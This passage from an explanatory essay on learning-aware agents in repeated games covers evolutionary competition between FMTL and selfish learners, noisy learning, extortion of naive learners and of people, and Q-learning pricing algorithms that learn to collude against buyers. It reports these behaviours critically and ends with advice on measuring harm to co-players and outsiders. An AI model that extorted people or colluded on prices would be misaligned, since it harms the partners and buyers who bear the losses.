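and otherwise pursues equality. Here d is the current difference in payoffs and σ sets how much inequality the learner tolerates. With σ at 0.1, the value for the prisoner's dilemma, the learner always pursues the sum when payoffs are equal. It does so 61% of the time at a difference of 0.1 and only 1% of the time at 0.3.

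On the 1/-1/2/0 scale, two selfish learners ended in mutual cooperation in about 6% of 100,000 runs. When one of the two used FMTL, over 99% of runs reached an efficient outcome. If both players start by always defecting, their payoffs are equal, so the FMTL learner begins to cooperate even though this lowers its own payoff. Once it falls behind, it favours changes that reduce the gap, which make its cooperation conditional. When the FMTL learner's policy rewards cooperation enough, the selfish learner does better by cooperating too, so FMTL changes what the partner learns without predicting any of the partner's updates.

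McAvoy and colleagues then let the two rules compete in a large population, where a rule spreads if its average payoff is above the population's average. The outcome depended on how long the players had been learning when the model compared their payoffs:

| Learning steps before comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about 20 | Selfish learning takes over |
| About 20 to 60 | Either rule can win, depending on how common it is at the start |
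| More than about 60 | FMTL takes over, even from a share of 1 in 1,000 |

FMTL takes over because selfish learners earn so little with each other, even though a selfish learner always earns at least as much as its FMTL partner. FMTL needs both of its objectives. Learners that pursued only the sum were exploited by selfish partners in most runs, and learners that pursued only equality often got equal but low payoffs.

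The result gives patient, self-interested developers a reason to abandon naive learning. It supports learning awareness less strongly, because the successful rule changes the agent's objective and doesn't anticipate the partner's learning. McAvoy and colleagues note that LOLA requires substantial information about the opponent. FMTL also needs some, since the learner has to judge how a change affects its partner's payoff. The figure of 60 steps can mislead, because the steps are small random trials, many of which the learner rejects. Comparing final payoffs also leaves out what the FMTL learner lost while learning.

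Couto, Santos and Hilbe (2025), in *Evolution of noisy learning in games*, let a different property evolve: how strongly a learner responds to payoffs. Their players mostly face single-round games, which they play many times. At each step, one player compares its current move with the alternative, given the other's current move, and switches with probability

1 / (1 + exp(-βg))

where g is what it would gain by switching. A learner with β = 0 switches at random, and one with a very high β switches only when it pays. In the prisoner's dilemma on the 1/-1/2/0 scale, cooperating always costs 1, so a learner cooperates in a share 1/(1 + exp(β)) of the rounds. That is 12% for β = 2 and 0.7% for β = 5. The average payoffs follow from the formula 2q - p in the first section:

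| | Other learner has β = 2 | Other learner has β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 0.12 and 0.12 | -0.11 and 0.23 |
| β = 5 | 0.23 and -0.11 | 0.01 and 0.01 |

The more sensitive learner always does better, but two sensitive learners earn less than two noisy ones. So in most of the prisoner's dilemmas that Couto and colleagues studied, sensitivity kept rising, and in their simulation the population's average payoff fell. Even if self-interested developers would adopt a rule, that is not evidence that the rule is good for them collectively.

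In many snowdrift games, by contrast, sensitivity settled at a finite level. In these games, a player does best to defect if the other cooperates, but cooperating alone is better than mutual defection. In one example, a player gets 1.5 for defecting alone, 1 if both cooperate, 0.1 for cooperating alone and 0 if both defect. Suppose a noisy learner (β = 2) is cooperating alone. Defecting would lower its payoff by 0.1, but it still switches with probability 0.45. Both players are then defecting, so the other, more sensitive learner (β = 16) would gain 0.1 by cooperating, and does so with probability 0.83 when its turn comes. If it does, the noisy learner's mistake has raised its own payoff to 1.5, and it is less likely to switch again because mutual cooperation would give it only 1.

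Evolution can favour a learner for its influence on others, even if the learner isn't aware of that influence. This supports the idea that influence is worth having, but not that it leads to cooperation. Couto and colleagues also briefly studied a repeated game in which learners choose between tit-for-tat and always defecting. Depending on how much the players discounted the future, sensitivity could rise without limit or settle, or the population could split into two groups.

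### Exploiting those who adapt

The main objection to deploying a learning-aware agent is that the skill that makes it a good partner for its equals also lets it exploit simpler or slower learners. Agents trained in mixed pools can cooperate with each other, but they still extort naive learners. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* warns that adversaries could exploit language-model agents by influencing what they learn, but suggests that shaping could also encourage cooperation.

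People adapt too, but they don't always learn what pays best. McAvoy and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which students played sixty rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against a fixed program, without being told what kind of opponent they had. Each player earned 30 cents if both cooperated and 10 cents if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 50 cents and the cooperator nothing. Against the most extortionate program, a student who always cooperated would have averaged about 19 cents a round, and the program about 37. Refusing to cooperate would cost the student about 9 cents a round and the program about 27.

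The students' cooperation with the extortionate program barely rose, from 31.3% in the first three rounds to 33.3% in the last three. Against a generous program that rewarded extra cooperation at the same rate, it rose from 31.3% to 85.4%. This suggests that extortion can fail against people who care about fairness, although only 28 students faced these two programs.

The difference disappeared in a related experiment where people knew they were playing a computer. Disclosing that an agent is a machine, which is desirable for other reasons, may therefore make people easier to extort. Students also cooperated somewhat more with a mildly extortionate program (39.5% over the whole game) than with the strongly extortionate one (29.6%). This is weak evidence because there were so few participants, but an agent that learns from people might find terms just mild enough for them to accept. This experiment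 didn't test that possibility, because its programs never changed their strategies.

One defense of learning-aware agents is that the learners they shape sometimes gain too, meaning they earn more than they would have against an ordinary agent. LOLA's naive partner gets 0.46 instead of 0.01, and the naive learners in CleanUp-lite also gained. But M-FOS and the language-model shaper leave their partners in the ordinary IPD worse off, so each agent has to be tested separately. Deploying only naive learners also has a drawback, since they tend to end up defecting against each other. Foerster and colleagues predict disastrous outcomes if artificial agents that take part in human society fail to develop reciprocity.

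Developers can train and test an agent against exploitation, but such training protects the agent and its owner and doesn't protect its partners. Training against exploiters made DUOS harder to exploit in matching pennies. DUOS was also trained this way in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, and it still exploited naive learners.

A developer who wants to protect partners would need to limit the agent's own behaviour, for example by rejecting any agent that leaves a naive learner worse off than an ordinary agent would. FMTL's fairness objective is a stricter version of that limit, built into training. Fairness lowers the agent's reward, since M-FOS earned 1.49 per round from a naive learner, while an equal split of full cooperation gives each player 1. Competing developers have a reason to avoid that loss, so a platform or regulator may have to require the limit.

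### When cooperation is collusion

Some agents ought not to cooperate. For example, two sellers that keep prices high cooperate at the expense of their buyers, who aren't players in the game and whose losses don't appear in its payoffs.

Suppose two sellers offer the same product. Each unit costs 1 to make, and each seller can charge 3 or 4. Ten buyers each want one unit and go to the cheaper seller, or split evenly if the prices are equal. Eight of them would pay up to 4, and the other two would pay at most 3.50.

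| | Seller's profit | Other seller's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 4 | 12 | 12 |
| Only the other seller charges less | 0 | 20 |
| Only this seller charges less | 20 | 0 |
| Both charge 3 | 10 | 10 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma in which charging 4 is the cooperative move. If both sellers learn to cooperate, their joint profit rises from 20 to 24. Eight buyers each pay 1 more, and the other two stop buying and each lose a benefit worth 0.50. The buyers lose 9 in total, more than twice what the sellers gain.

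*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) showed that pricing algorithms can learn to collude without being instructed to. In a simulated market, Q-learning algorithms consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price, without communicating. When one algorithm cut its price, the others punished it with lower prices for a while, then gradually returned to high prices.

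These were ordinary learners, like the Q-learners that can learn to cooperate in the IPD, so avoiding learning-aware methods does not rule out collusion. Their result also doesn't show how much learning awareness would add. It could make collusion more common, because it is meant to find reciprocity where naive learners fail to, and sellers can use reciprocity to punish price cuts.

The replies to the exploitation objection don't help here. Both sellers gain, so checking that no learner is worse off would reveal no problem. The sellers would also pass the tests in the previous section, because they do well together, don't let a constant price-cutter exploit them and return to cooperation after a single defection. In a market, the developer should treat the last result as evidence of collusion if a forced price cut triggers retaliation and then a return to high prices. The developer should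 also compare prices with those the sellers would charge if they competed, and count the buyers' losses.

### What a deployer needs to find out

A deployer first needs to know whether and how the other agents learn. If they are naive learners and the deployed agent trained against naive learners, its high returns may come from exploiting them. If they are also learning-aware, the result depends on what they trained against, as the two M-FOS outcomes show. If their policies never change, there is no learning to shape, and a fixed reciprocal policy may do as well. A deployer who can't find out which kind the others are should at least test the agent against all three.

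Whether shaping yields a net gain in time depends on how fast the other agents adapt. In the earlier example of a learner that adjusts its probability of cooperating, an agent that starts reciprocating comes out ahead only after more than 21 plays if the learner's step size is 0.01. If the other system retrains once a month, the deployer would wait nearly two years to recover what it gave up. A naive agent would therefore look better in any early trial, just as selfish learning wins over short horizons in McAvoy and colleagues' model.

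Finally, the deployer needs to know who loses when the other agents make concessions. In a negotiation between two companies' agents, the other company is worse off when its agent concedes, but it can retrain or withdraw the agent if the terms are bad. A person who deals with the learning-aware agent directly may be unable to do either. When two sellers stop undercutting each other, neither loses overall, because their customers pay higher prices. The deployer should therefore record payoffs for its own agent, for each co-player and for people outside the game, and compare all three with the payoffs from deploying an ordinary learner instead.
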